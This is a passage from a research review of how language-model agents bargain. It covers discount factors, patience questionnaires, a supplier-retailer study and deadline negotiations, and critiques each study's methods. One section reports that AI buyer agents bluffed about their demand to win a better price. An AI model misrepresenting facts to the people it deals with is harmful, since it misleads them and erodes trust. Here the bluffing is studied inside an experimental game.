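Five of these six models are small enough to run on a laptop. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the *Nash demand game*, both players name the share they want at the same time and get it only if the demands add up to no more than the whole. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, which is more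 cautious than demanding half. If both players demand 40%, a fifth of the money goes to nobody.

Affonso tested his strongest models only once for each game and opponent, and the opponents were fixed programs. Most of his games also ran for ten rounds against the same opponent, so a generous offer in round one can be a way to gain more in later rounds. His results suggest that near-even offers are still common among strong models from 2026, but these offers are weaker evidence of fairness than offers in a single ultimatum game would be.

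Models may also tend to name a "fair price" outside these games. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked small and mid-sized open models for the lowest price at which they would sell a mug, a notebook or another cheap object, and the highest price they would pay for it. People usually want more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, but every model tested did the reverse. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17, and its average buying price was $7.89. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness makes models name a fair price where the question calls for a self-interested one. To check whether the model had imagined an owner trying to get rid of the object, they described it as a gift that someone else wanted to buy. The selling price still stayed below the buying price.

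### Discount factors worked out from prices

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024) was an early attempt to measure a model's patience from its bargaining. It studied Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model from 2023, so its numbers are out of date, but later researchers face the same problem of interpretation.

Deng and colleagues first ran negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit, and they prompted both agents to be patient. They gave the seller ten possible costs and the buyer ten possible values, all between $1,000 and $1,900, and ran ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations. The agents reached a deal in 91.8% of the conversations where one could benefit both sides. They also reached a deal in about 5% of the conversations where none could, which meant one agent had broken its limit.

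To compare prices across sales of different sizes, Deng and colleagues used a *normalized price bias*:

**bias = (price − cost) / (value − cost) − 1/2**

The bias is 0 at the midpoint, 0.5 if the seller takes the whole surplus and −0.5 if the buyer does. It averaged about 8.7% of the surplus, though Deng and colleagues describe this as prices within 8.7% of the fair price. If the seller's cost is 1,000 dollars and the buyer's value is 1,800, a bias of 8.7% puts the price about 70 dollars from the midpoint of 1,400, whereas 8.7% of the midpoint price would be 122 dollars.

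The most likely cause of this result is that the same model, with mirror-image prompts, bargained on both sides. A habit of fairness can't directly explain it, because neither agent knew the other's limit and so neither could calculate the midpoint. The result isn't good evidence of patience either, since Rubinstein's formula assumes that both sides know both limits. Deng and colleagues recognize that two equally weak bargainers would produce the same prices, but they reject that explanation because the example conversations look competent.

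Two of those conversations also show how an average can mislead. In both, the seller's cost is 1,000 and the buyer's value is 1,100. One ends at 1,100, which gives the seller the whole surplus, and the other ends at 1,000, which gives it to the buyer. The average is the fair price of 1,050, even though neither deal was fair.

In a second set of negotiations, the agents knew each other's limits, as the theory requires. The seller's cost was always 1,000, and the buyer's value ranged from 1,000 to 2,900. Deng and colleagues compared agents told to be patient with agents told they were busy and wanted to close quickly. The seller always made the first offer.

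With equal discount factors d, the first proposer's share is 1 / (1 + d), so the bias should equal 1 / (1 + d) − 1/2. Solving for d gives

**d = 1 / (bias + 1/2) − 1**

- Agents told to hurry had an average bias of 0.28, so the seller took 78% of the surplus. One divided by 0.78 is 1.28, and d is 0.28.
- Agents told to be patient had an average bias of 0.13, so the seller took 63%. One divided by 0.63 is 1.59, and d is 0.59.

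For the bicycle, these shares would mean prices of 278 and 263.

Two facts support the idea that the agents behaved as if they had discount factors. The prompt to hurry moved the price in the direction the theory predicts. The seller's share also stayed roughly constant once the buyer's value reached 2,000, which fits Rubinstein's game, where the share doesn't depend on the size of the surplus. Deng and colleagues averaged only this stable half of the data.

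### Was the seller's premium really impatience?

Taken literally, the patient agents' discount factor of 0.59 means that a gain loses 41% of its value with every round of delay, which few people would call patient. Two truly patient agents, with factors of 0.99, would have had a bias of about 0.0025, one fiftieth of what Deng and colleagues measured.

It also fits badly with how the agents haggled. In the conversation that ended at 1,100, the buyer had earlier offered 1,050, a gain of 50 for the seller. The seller noted in its hidden strategy that the offer was acceptable, refused it in the hope of more, and got a gain of 100 at least two rounds later. To a seller with a discount factor of 0.59, that later gain would have been worth at most 35 when it refused the 50. The limits were hidden in this conversation, so the seller was gambling, but it acted as if it would lose little by waiting.

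The main weakness in the inference is that the seller always moved first. Any advantage sellers had therefore looks like an advantage from moving first, which counts as impatience under the formula. Gemini 1.0 Ultra may have bargained harder when its prompt called it a seller, or given too much weight to the opening price when it was the buyer. Nearly all the later models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better as sellers than as buyers.

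Letting the buyer open in half of the negotiations would separate the two causes. If impatience explains the premium, the premium should pass to the buyer when the buyer opens, changing the bias from 0.13 to −0.13. If the model simply favors sellers, the bias should stay positive. Suppose, hypothetically, that the bias were 0.05 when the buyer opened. Half the difference between 0.13 and 0.05, or 0.04, would be roughly the value of moving first, and their average, 0.09, would be roughly the value of being the seller. A first-mover premium of 0.04 implies a discount factor of 0.85, rather than the 0.59 implied by a premium of 0.13.

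The formula also assumes that both agents play the equilibrium. An agent might instead open high, concede a fixed fraction of the gap each time and accept when the offers get close. The seller's share could then be the same at every size of surplus without any discounting. Later evidence suggests that bargaining outcomes don't depend much on a discount factor in the prompt. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that removing the discount factor left the main outcomes intact, though the bargaining took longer.

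Another problem is that the instruction to hurry also told the agents to concede on price if necessary. The seller's prompt told it to close quickly "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price", and the buyer's prompt had a matching change. A buyer that follows such an instruction will accept a somewhat high first offer without needing to weigh present against future gains.

Another version of the experiment by Deng and colleagues best illustrates how little an even split proves about patience. Both agents were told to hurry, but only the buyer knew both limits. The average bias for values of 2,000 and above was about 0, so the splits were even on average, because the buyer's extra information canceled the seller's advantage from going first. Someone who saw only the prices and applied the formula to them would get a discount factor of 1 and conclude that the agents were perfectly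 patient, although their prompts told them to hurry.

### Patience in questionnaires

Psychologists measure patience more directly, by asking people to choose between money now and more money later. The usual model is

**V = A / (1 + kD)**

where V is what a sum A is worth today if it comes after D days. The number k is the *discount rate*, and a higher k means less patience. Unlike a discount factor, it is 0 for someone who doesn't mind waiting at all.

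Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 such choices, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. One choice is between $31 today and $85 in a week. A person who finds these equally attractive has a k of (85/31 − 1) / 7, or about 0.25. The scoring method picks the k that agrees with the most of a person's answers.

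Gemini and Claude, which the results table lists without version numbers, both had a k of 0.0016. The human controls in the original study had 0.013. The difference is large in money. For 100 dollars in 30 days:

- at k = 0.0016, the value today is 100 / 1.048, or 95.42 dollars;
- at k = 0.013, the value today is 100 / 1.39, or 71.94 dollars.

Offered 90 dollars today instead, a typical control would take it, and Gemini or Claude would choose to wait.

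The exact figure is less reliable than the direction. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, also scored 0.0016. The scoring can return only a limited set of values, which lie between the break-even rates of the 27 questions, so models with somewhat different preferences can get the same k.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues got very different results for two Qwen3 models with a finer test, which kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum until the model changed its answer. On the ordinary questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, which made it about five times more patient than the human controls. In the finer test its median k was 0.018, which made it less patient than the controls. When it could reason in writing before answering, it often chose the immediate sum over every later amount on offer. It chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week, and its stated reason was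 that immediate money is useful for "immediate needs or opportunities". Gemini and Claude did not take the finer test, so it is unknown whether their patience is more stable.

Stronger models understand the basic logic of delay. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and stated a date by which the result would count. If the date was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose the smaller sum in 95% to 100% of these cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model they examined most closely, chose the sum that would come too late about half the time, and mostly picked whichever option came first in the prompt. Passing this test shows that a model can rule out a payment that comes too late, but not how much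 money it would give up to avoid a delay.

Some models' choices are too disorderly for any discount rate to describe. Tak and colleagues offered open models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, smaller sums sooner or larger sums later, with delays of up to 180 days, and estimated the premium each model needed to wait. Anyone who discounts the future needs a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models did not show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for longer waits, even with its reasoning mode on. Qwen3-8B was the clear exception, yet in the finer test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, it had a measurable switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions. Fitting a smooth curve to many choices can therefore hide erratic behavior that shows up when the same kind of choice is examined one at a time.

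### Why patient answers need not mean patient bargaining

A model answering a questionnaire neither receives the money nor waits for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that people's stated preferences differ systematically from the choices they make when they have to live with the result, and that the same may be true of AI models.

The questionnaire also measures patience over days, while a round of bargaining between two agents may take seconds. For a k of 0.0016 to produce the discount factor of 0.59 that Deng and colleagues inferred, each round would have to last about 434 days. The two numbers come from different models, since the Gemini that answered the questionnaire was presumably newer than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But a gap this large makes it unlikely that both measures reflect the same trait.

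If the patience that agents show on questionnaires carried over to bargaining, it would give them a large advantage over less patient opponents. An agent with a k of 0.0016 and a person with a k of 0.013 have discount factors of 0.9984 and 0.9872 for a day's delay. If they bargain at one round a day and the agent proposes first, Rubinstein's formula gives it 89% of the surplus. Against another agent with the same k, it would get 50.04%. A habit of fairness would also produce an even split between two such agents, so only the unequal pairing could show whether patience or fairness explains the result.

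The evidence on concessions counts against a simple link between patience and bargaining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 conceded too quickly in AgoraBench even though delay didn't reduce the simulation's measure of savings, so its quick concessions need not have come from a high discount rate. Bargaining well also takes a willingness to refuse offers and a good guess about the other side's limit, and asking a model to choose between $31 today and $85 next week doesn't test either.

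An agent's own patience may not be the right thing to measure, because the agent bargains on someone else's behalf. If its principal has to sell a bicycle before moving on Friday, it needs to act on that deadline, and it shouldn't hurry when its principal has none.

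## When told how costly delay is to each side, do they bargain accordingly?

Experimenters can tell both agents each side's discount factor, vary those factors, and check whether the split changes as theory predicts. This avoids having to guess how patient the agents are. The largest such experiment is *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu. The July 2026 version covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the newest from late 2025.

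### A supplier and a retailer

The seller is a supplier that makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer is a retailer that sells it for $60. They negotiate the quantity and the total payment. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. The buyer knows which, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Unsold units are worth nothing.

With high demand, the best order is 80 units. The buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them for $4,561, and the 80 units cost $2,400 to make, so the surplus is $2,161. With low demand, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is $961. The payment determines how much of the surplus each side gets.

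Liang and Xu gave the discounting as a formula in the prompts. Each agent is told both sides' discount factors and the ten-round limit, and both score zero if they fail to agree. When proposing, an agent writes private reasoning, an offer and a message to the other side.

In the core experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself under four pairs of discount factors. Each pair was tested with high and low demand, and with the buyer or the seller opening. Running every combination 15 times produced 2,160 negotiations. The remaining negotiations changed the prompt or the model, or paired different models.

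The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs based on the other's offers. Rubinstein's formula doesn't apply directly because the seller doesn't know the demand. In this equilibrium, the two sides agree at once if the buyer opens. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Bargaining lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

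### Patience moves the split, but too little

The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus before discounting, averaged over all nine models.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share with the models | Rounds the models took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% | 2.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% | 3.09 |
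| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% | 2.63 |

The models responded in the direction that theory predicts, unlike Weg's human subjects, who gave the less patient side more. But their response was only about two fifths as large as predicted. Between the top and bottom rows, the equilibrium share falls by 78.3 points and the models' share by 30.7.

The models also responded unevenly. Cutting the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share, but when models played the buyer, its share barely fell. The further cut to 0.4 lowered it by 11 points, close to the predicted 12. Perhaps the models react only when one side's disadvantage is very obvious, but four pairs of numbers are too few to establish that.

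Liang and Xu also measured how much of the variation in the buyer's share is explained by patience, the level of demand, who opened and how capable the models were. Among deals in which neither side lost money, these four factors together explain only 15.4% of the variation. Patience accounts for 90% of that, or about 14% of the whole. The analysis omits the company that made the model. A rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviation is that, across all deals, the maker accounts for about 13% of the variation and patience for about 10%.

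Making the first offer hardly helped. Buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, a gap of 1.3 points. With full information, Rubinstein's formula predicts a gap of 5 to 9 points for each of the four pairs, with an average of 8. The benchmark with private information implies a gap of about 4 points. The models' gap was smaller than both, even though their prompts included the rule that the proposer gets the larger share. One reason may be that they seldom accepted the first offer. When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, they accepted it in only 8.5% of negotiations.

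The ten-round limit makes this result harder to interpret, because the side that opens does not make the tenth offer. When both discount factors are 0.9 and both sides have full information, working backwards from round ten turns the opener's average advantage of 8 points into a disadvantage of about 4. The limit hardly changes the predicted shares in the top and bottom rows of the table once they are averaged over who opens. The weak response to patience is therefore much better supported than the missing first-mover advantage.

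### Faster when delay is costly, but still slow

The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the core negotiations and secured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice the benchmark. After discounting, they lost 33.8% of the surplus, compared with 3.6% in equilibrium.

The agents settled sooner when delay reduced the value of a deal more sharply. Negotiations took 3.39 rounds when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. That was still too slow for the buyer, whose 40.2% share of the surplus is worth 16.1% if the deal comes in round two and 6.4% in round three. The delay used up much of the buyer's gain over the 13.1% it would get in theory.

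Liang and Xu then ran 540 negotiations with no mention of discounting or patience in the prompts, and compared them with negotiations in which both discount factors were 0.9. Without the mention, the average number of rounds rose from 3.39 to 4.02. Gemini 2.5 Flash slowed down the most, from 2.77 rounds to 4.62. The buyer's average share hardly changed, at 54.1% compared with 51.5%.

They conclude that the discount factor acts as a cue about pace rather than a substantive influence on the results. That goes too far as a claim about who gets what. Removing two equal discount factors gives neither side an advantage, so we would expect the split to stay the same even if the agents took patience seriously. The unequal pairs test whether patience affects the split, and the split did change in those cases.

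The opening offers explain part of the delay. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two efficient orders, which suits neither kind of buyer. Buyers that made the first offer came close to the efficient quantity, proposing 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Their negotiations took just as long, though, because the two sides then haggled over the price.

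GPT-5.2's negotiations averaged 2.53 rounds with high reasoning effort, down from 2.95 with low effort. The buyer's share also fell, from 41.4% to 36.5%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Bluffing at the wrong times

A buyer with high demand can pretend that its demand is low. It then orders only 40 units, at the price that a buyer with low demand would pay. Whether this is worth doing depends on patience, as the study's formulas show. Suppose the buyer opens, the seller's discount factor is 0.9, and the seller would believe the bluff:

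- A buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 1,137 dollars by being honest and 745 by bluffing. Honesty pays because the buyer can keep more than half of a much larger surplus.
- A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 earns 338 dollars by being honest and 389 by bluffing. It can keep so little of the larger surplus that hiding it is the better choice.

Impatient buyers should therefore bluff more. To test this, Liang and Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5 read each buyer's messages and private reasoning and label its strategy. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand buyers in only 1.3%, so the bluffing came mainly from the buyers who could gain from it. But high-demand buyers bluffed less when they were impatient. Their rate was 17.8% when both sides were patient and 9.2% when the buyer's discount factor was 0.4.

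The labels are approximate, but the difference is large and in the wrong direction. A buyer in a hurry may have tried to close the deal instead of planning a deception. That would fit the faster settlements and suggests that the models treated a low discount factor as a reason to hurry, without working out how it changed their best strategy.

### Differences between the makers

In self-play, buyers took 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The models also differed by maker in how strongly they responded to patience. The table shows how the buyer's share changed when the buyer's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.4 and the seller's stayed at 0.9.

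| Maker | Buyer's share at 0.9 | Buyer's share at 0.4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32.4% | 23.4% | −9.0 |
| Google | 51.0% | 28.5% | −22.5 |
| Alibaba | 70.2% | 68.3% | −1.9 |
| Equilibrium | 51.3% | 13.1% | −38.2 |

Google's models responded to delay costs as predicted, but more weakly. The Qwen models barely responded, and their impatient buyers took more than two thirds of the surplus, well past an equal split. Qwen accounts for much of the gap between the overall average of 40.2% and the benchmark of 13.1%. Liang and Xu's description of a universal compression towards equal shares therefore fits these figures poorly.

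The flagship, Qwen3-Max, is the extreme case. Its buyers averaged 91.4% of the surplus across the four pairs of discount factors, and 90.4% when both sides were equally patient. These averages imply that even its most impatient buyers took at least 75%. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to quote a price slightly above cost, which gives the surplus away however patient the seller is.

OpenAI's small response in the table is partly due to GPT-4o-mini, an older model that did unusually badly as a buyer when both sides were patient. OpenAI's models reacted more strongly to the seller's impatience, and their buyers took 62.9% of the surplus when the seller's discount factor was 0.4 and the buyer's was 0.9. Overall, their buyers' share ranged from 23.4% to 62.9%, which is about half as wide a range as theory predicts. The range was almost as wide, from 37.4% to 75.5%, when a retail price of 120 dollars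 made the surplus much larger.

The older models were also weak at arithmetic. One side lost money in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and in 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, although the prompts forbade such deals. The three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, made no such deals in self-play, so failing to check whether a contract is profitable does not explain why they depart from the equilibrium.

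When the flagship models bargained with each other, patience again had a large but insufficient effect. Buyers took 80.6% when they were the patient side and 46.1% when they were the impatient side. Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. GPT-5.2 took 54.7% and 43.3%. Qwen3-Max took about 60% as a buyer but only 27.3% as a seller, so its large buyer shares in self-play came partly from facing a weak seller.

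Gemini 3 Pro also took patience into account most visibly. It discussed the two discount factors directly in its private reasoning, and its first offers claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus. As a buyer, it raised its price by $7.60 a unit when the seller was the patient side and by $2.10 when it was. Qwen3-Max raised its price by between $5.50 and $6.70 under every pair of discount factors. GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits and covering costs.

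Among OpenAI's models, greater capability helped. A GPT-5.2 seller kept 64.8% of the surplus against a GPT-5-mini buyer, while a GPT-5-mini seller kept 47.7% against a GPT-5.2 buyer. Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller shows that this doesn't hold across companies.

It is unclear why models from different makers bargain differently. Persuasion isn't the only reason, because when the two sides could exchange only numbers, Qwen's buyers still averaged 67% of the surplus, compared with 52% for OpenAI's and 46% for Google's. Messages did matter for some models, though. GPT-4o-mini's buyers, for example, took 39.8% with messages and 64.1% without. Another possible cause is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behavior. Liang and Xu argue that if this training made all models accommodating in the same way, their results should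 lean in the same direction, but Qwen's favor buyers and OpenAI's favor sellers. This rules out one bias common to all the models, but feedback training could still be a cause, because each company collects its own ratings and may reward different behavior.

The prompts may favor the buyer. The buyer's prompt has a heading about its "private advantage", and the seller's has one about its "information disadvantage". A seller told it is at a disadvantage may settle for less, whatever its discount factor. All the models had the same pair of prompts, so the wording alone can't explain why models from different makers differ, but it makes it hard to treat any single buyer share as a model's natural tendency.

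### Should a principal tell its agent the truth about delay?

An agent's discount factor is only a number in a prompt, so the principal can make the agent more or less patient than the principal's real losses from delay would justify. Those losses depend on processes that take much longer than a round of bargaining, such as contract approval by the principal's staff.

To test whether this could be beneficial, Liang and Xu prompted one side with a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then calculated what each deal would be worth to a principal whose real discount factor was 0.9 or 0.7.

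When the principal's real discount factor was 0.9, stating it truthfully in the prompt was best on average for sellers with all nine models, but for buyers with only four. With the other five, buyers earned more when the prompt made the model less patient than its principal. The largest gains were $278 per negotiation with GPT-4o-mini and $234 with GPT-5-mini, both at a prompted factor of 0.7. These gains equal about 18% and 15% of the average surplus, which was about $1,560.

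Under Rubinstein's formula, a buyer who makes the first offer to a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 should get 52.6% of the surplus if the buyer's own discount factor is also 0.9, but only 27% if it is 0.7. On average, buyers played by the models took almost the same share at 0.7 as at 0.9, and at 0.7 they settled sooner and failed to agree less often. If the opponent doesn't exploit impatience, a slightly impatient buyer can save time without giving up much of the surplus.

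When the real discount factor was 0.7, agents often did better if the prompt overstated their patience. With seven of the nine models, sellers did best when told the factor was 0.9. Buyers did best when told the real factor with four models, 0.9 with three and 0.4 with two.

The average gain from choosing the best setting is inflated because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings separately for each model, level of demand and opening side, with only 15 negotiations per setting. The best of three noisy averages will usually beat the truthful setting by luck alone. Their statistical tests show that the prompted factor affected earnings, but a principal who copied the winning settings should expect to gain less than the reported averages of 75 dollars for buyers and 18 dollars for sellers at a real factor of 0.9.

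A more serious limitation is that both agents read the same discount factors. When the principal's number changed, the opponent's prompt changed too, and the opponent had no reason to doubt it. Real principals can instruct only their own agents. The other side would have to infer a principal's patience from the offers, and would have good reason to distrust any claim about it. The experiment also does not show what happens when both principals choose their prompts strategically.

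### Other experiments with stated discount factors

An earlier experiment, *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), had 13 models from 2024 and early 2025 divide sums of $100 to $1 million by alternating offers. Each player had a discount factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, and the players knew each other's discount factors in some games but not in others. The data cover about 33,700 of these games.

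Knowing the other side's discount factor made the splits slightly less equal. It lowered the fairness score by 3 to 4 points, on a scale where an equal split scores 100 and a 70 to 30 split scores 84. That fits a theory in which the more patient side uses its advantage, but the score doesn't show which side gained. The theory also predicts that players who know both discount factors will agree at once and lose nothing to delay, but the share of the money left after discounting was 1 to 3 points lower in games where they knew both.

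A public competition in 2026 used the same games, with people, language model agents and rule-based programs as opponents. Srivastava and Aglan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a rule-based program that used no language model during play. From its records, they estimated the smallest share that opponents would accept.

More patient opponents held out for more, but the difference was again too small. If the program loses 5% a round and the AI agent moves first, an agent that loses nothing by waiting would accept about 51% of the money, and one that loses 20% a round would accept 28%. Rubinstein's formula for an endless game gives 100% and 17%, but it is only a rough guide here because these games had a known last round. Some of the agents may have been rule-based, so these figures are weaker evidence about language models than the supply-chain study.

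Srivastava and Aglan also replayed their program's games against such opponents with different rules. A version that relied only on the theory's equilibrium shares ranked about 5 to 8 percentile points lower than the final program, even in replays that took every opponent move from the records. A version that always proposed an equal split and refused anything less, except in a known last round, ranked lower by about the same amount. The best rules used the equilibrium as a rough guide and adjusted their demands to what earlier players had earned.

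Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, reached a similar compromise. This entry calculated its offers with Rubinstein's formula and, when the opponent's discount factor was hidden, estimated it from the opponent's demands. In one game, a single demand raised the estimate from 0.82 to 0.92, and the program changed a fair opening into a large concession. When discount factors were close to 1, the formula could also set the program's demand at everything or nothing. Arnold made the estimate respond more slowly and limited the calculated shares to between 30% and 70%.

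Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two small Llama models trade through alternating offers but gave them no discount factors, so the experiment did not test patience.

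## Do they keep track of deadlines and passing time?

A discount factor reduces the value of a deal with every round of delay. Under a deadline, waiting may do no harm until time runs out and the negotiators lose the whole deal, so they need to know whether there is time for another exchange of offers.

Suppose the seller of the bicycle, who won't go below 200 dollars, has an offer of 240 and expects the buyer to agree to 260 if there is time for one more exchange. Accepting gains the seller 40 dollars. Refusing gains 60 if the exchange finishes in time and nothing otherwise, so refusing is better on average only if the chance of finishing is above two thirds. The seller should probably refuse with ten minutes left and accept with ten seconds left, but can't make that choice without keeping track of time.

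### Why people settle at the last minute

People often reach agreement just before a deadline. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil court cases in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Agreements also cluster near the deadline in laboratory experiments, and the details of the game affect this timing less than they affect the terms of the deals.

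One explanation is that whoever makes the last possible offer can make it an ultimatum. Gneezy and colleagues tested this with a game in which a proposer divides 25 tokens and may raise the offer after each refusal. Both players must get at least one token. Without a deadline, the responder should in theory get 24 tokens, because a proposer who cares only about money will always raise the offer rather than end up with nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token.

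Accepted offers averaged 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. The deadline helped proposers, but much less than theory predicts. It also reduced the share of games that ended in agreement, from 87% without a deadline to 78% with a one-minute deadline. Players could see an on-screen clock throughout.

### Why counting turns is easier than counting seconds

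A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It can count the turns in a negotiation because each one appears in the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show how many seconds have passed unless someone adds that information.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes two gaps in the information a model has about time. The model does not run while the other side composes a message, so a fifty-word reply looks the same whether it took five seconds or five hours. The model could in principle estimate how long its own writing takes from the number of tokens it has produced, but only if it had information about its speed.

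### A job offer against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tests whether agents adapt to a real deadline. Two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate, who negotiate seven terms, including salary, vacation and starting date. Each has a private table showing how many points it earns for each outcome. Their interests are directly opposed on salary, but both can gain by trading concessions on other terms. Starting on the earliest date instead of the latest gains the manager 4,000 points and costs the candidate 1,200, while the maximum vacation gains the candidate 4,000 and costs the manager 1,200.

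Adding up the tables gives a combined value of 23,800 points for the best contract. Each side has an outside option worth 4,500, so they get 9,000 in total if they walk away.

The agents have 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Generating an answer uses up some of this time, and each message also uses up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words per minute. The prompts state this rate, but the agents have no clock. In one condition, they learn only the total time, at the start. In the other, they also see the time left at every turn, such as "137 seconds left".

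The main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT in November 2025. Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each limit and condition. The table gives the percentage that ended in a deal.

| Time limit | Told only the total time | Told the time left at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

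Agents that saw the time left accepted 4.5% of offers, while the others accepted 0.6%. This is mostly the same result counted another way, because every deal needs exactly one acceptance. But the offers had not become more generous, and after controlling for the time limit and the offer's value to the agent receiving it, the odds of acceptance were still more than six times as high for agents that saw the time left.

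When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, including 99% with a limit of five. Under the clock, the agents that knew only the total time exchanged 6.7 messages on average and nearly always failed to reach a deal. They had time for enough messages, but they kept making counteroffers until time ran out.

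These agents seem to have bargained at their usual pace whatever the time limit was. Their refusals alone might look like patience, but a patient negotiator would still accept a good offer before time ran out. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay, the agents always reached a deal if they had two minutes or more, with or without a countdown. With 30 seconds, they reached a deal in 1% of negotiations without the countdown and 84% with it.

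The results come mostly from this one scenario. In a harder negotiation over hiring an animator, the agents reached no deals without the countdown, and with it they reached deals in 3% to 5% of negotiations at the three longest time limits.

### Do they misjudge the time, or fail to act on it?

The turn limits rule out the explanation that the model can't negotiate a deal in a few messages. At least two others remain. The agents may not know how much time has passed, or they may be able to work it out but not change their behavior accordingly. As Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge, the countdown alone can't distinguish between these, because it both tells the agents the time and reminds them of the deadline.

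They tried three other prompts. The first put the words "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" before each message from the other side but did not give the time left. This produced more deals than the countdown did, so GPT-5.1-chat-latest did not need an exact time in order to settle.

The second repeated the total time limit at every turn, which raised that model's deal rate only from 2.3% to 6.7%. Tests with a countdown in the same batch had a deal rate of 23%, so reminding the model that a deadline exists is not enough.

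The third told the agents to estimate the time themselves before each reply, by counting the words so far and dividing by 2.5 words per second. These are the percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal, from tests in May 2026:

| Model | Told only the total time | Told to estimate the time left | Told the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
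| GPT-5 mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest failed mainly in strategy. When told to estimate the elapsed time, it did so well enough to reach more deals than with the countdown, but it didn't estimate time usefully without that instruction. The estimate was also fairly easy. Its negotiations averaged 627 words, which take about 250 seconds to speak, so counting words would have accounted for most of the elapsed time.

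GPT-4.1 did better when it estimated the time left and better still when given the true figure, which suggests that it had trouble both tracking time and acting on it. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse when it made the estimate. One problem is that the word count leaves out the time a model spends reasoning, which was considerable for GPT-5 mini, but that can't be the whole explanation. Without the speaking delay, GPT-5 mini reached deals in at least 95% of negotiations when told only the total time, but in only 21% to 60% when told to estimate the time left. The instruction itself seems to have hurt its performance, perhaps by slowing each reply.

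Sehgal and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how well someone who heard the time limit once and had no clock would do. Gneezy's subjects had a clock, so they are better compared with the agents that saw a countdown. Those agents still failed to agree in two thirds of their negotiations, but they had to settle seven terms, while Gneezy's subjects had the easier task of bargaining over a single sum.

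### Long messages and long thoughts

The other models differed widely, partly because some used up the available time in very few messages. The middle three columns show negotiations in which the agents were given only the total time.

| Model | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message | Messages per negotiation | Deals, total time only | Deals, time left stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
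| GPT-4.1 | 106 | 0 | 5.8 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 48 | 0 | 7.7 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 1,498 | 3.8 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
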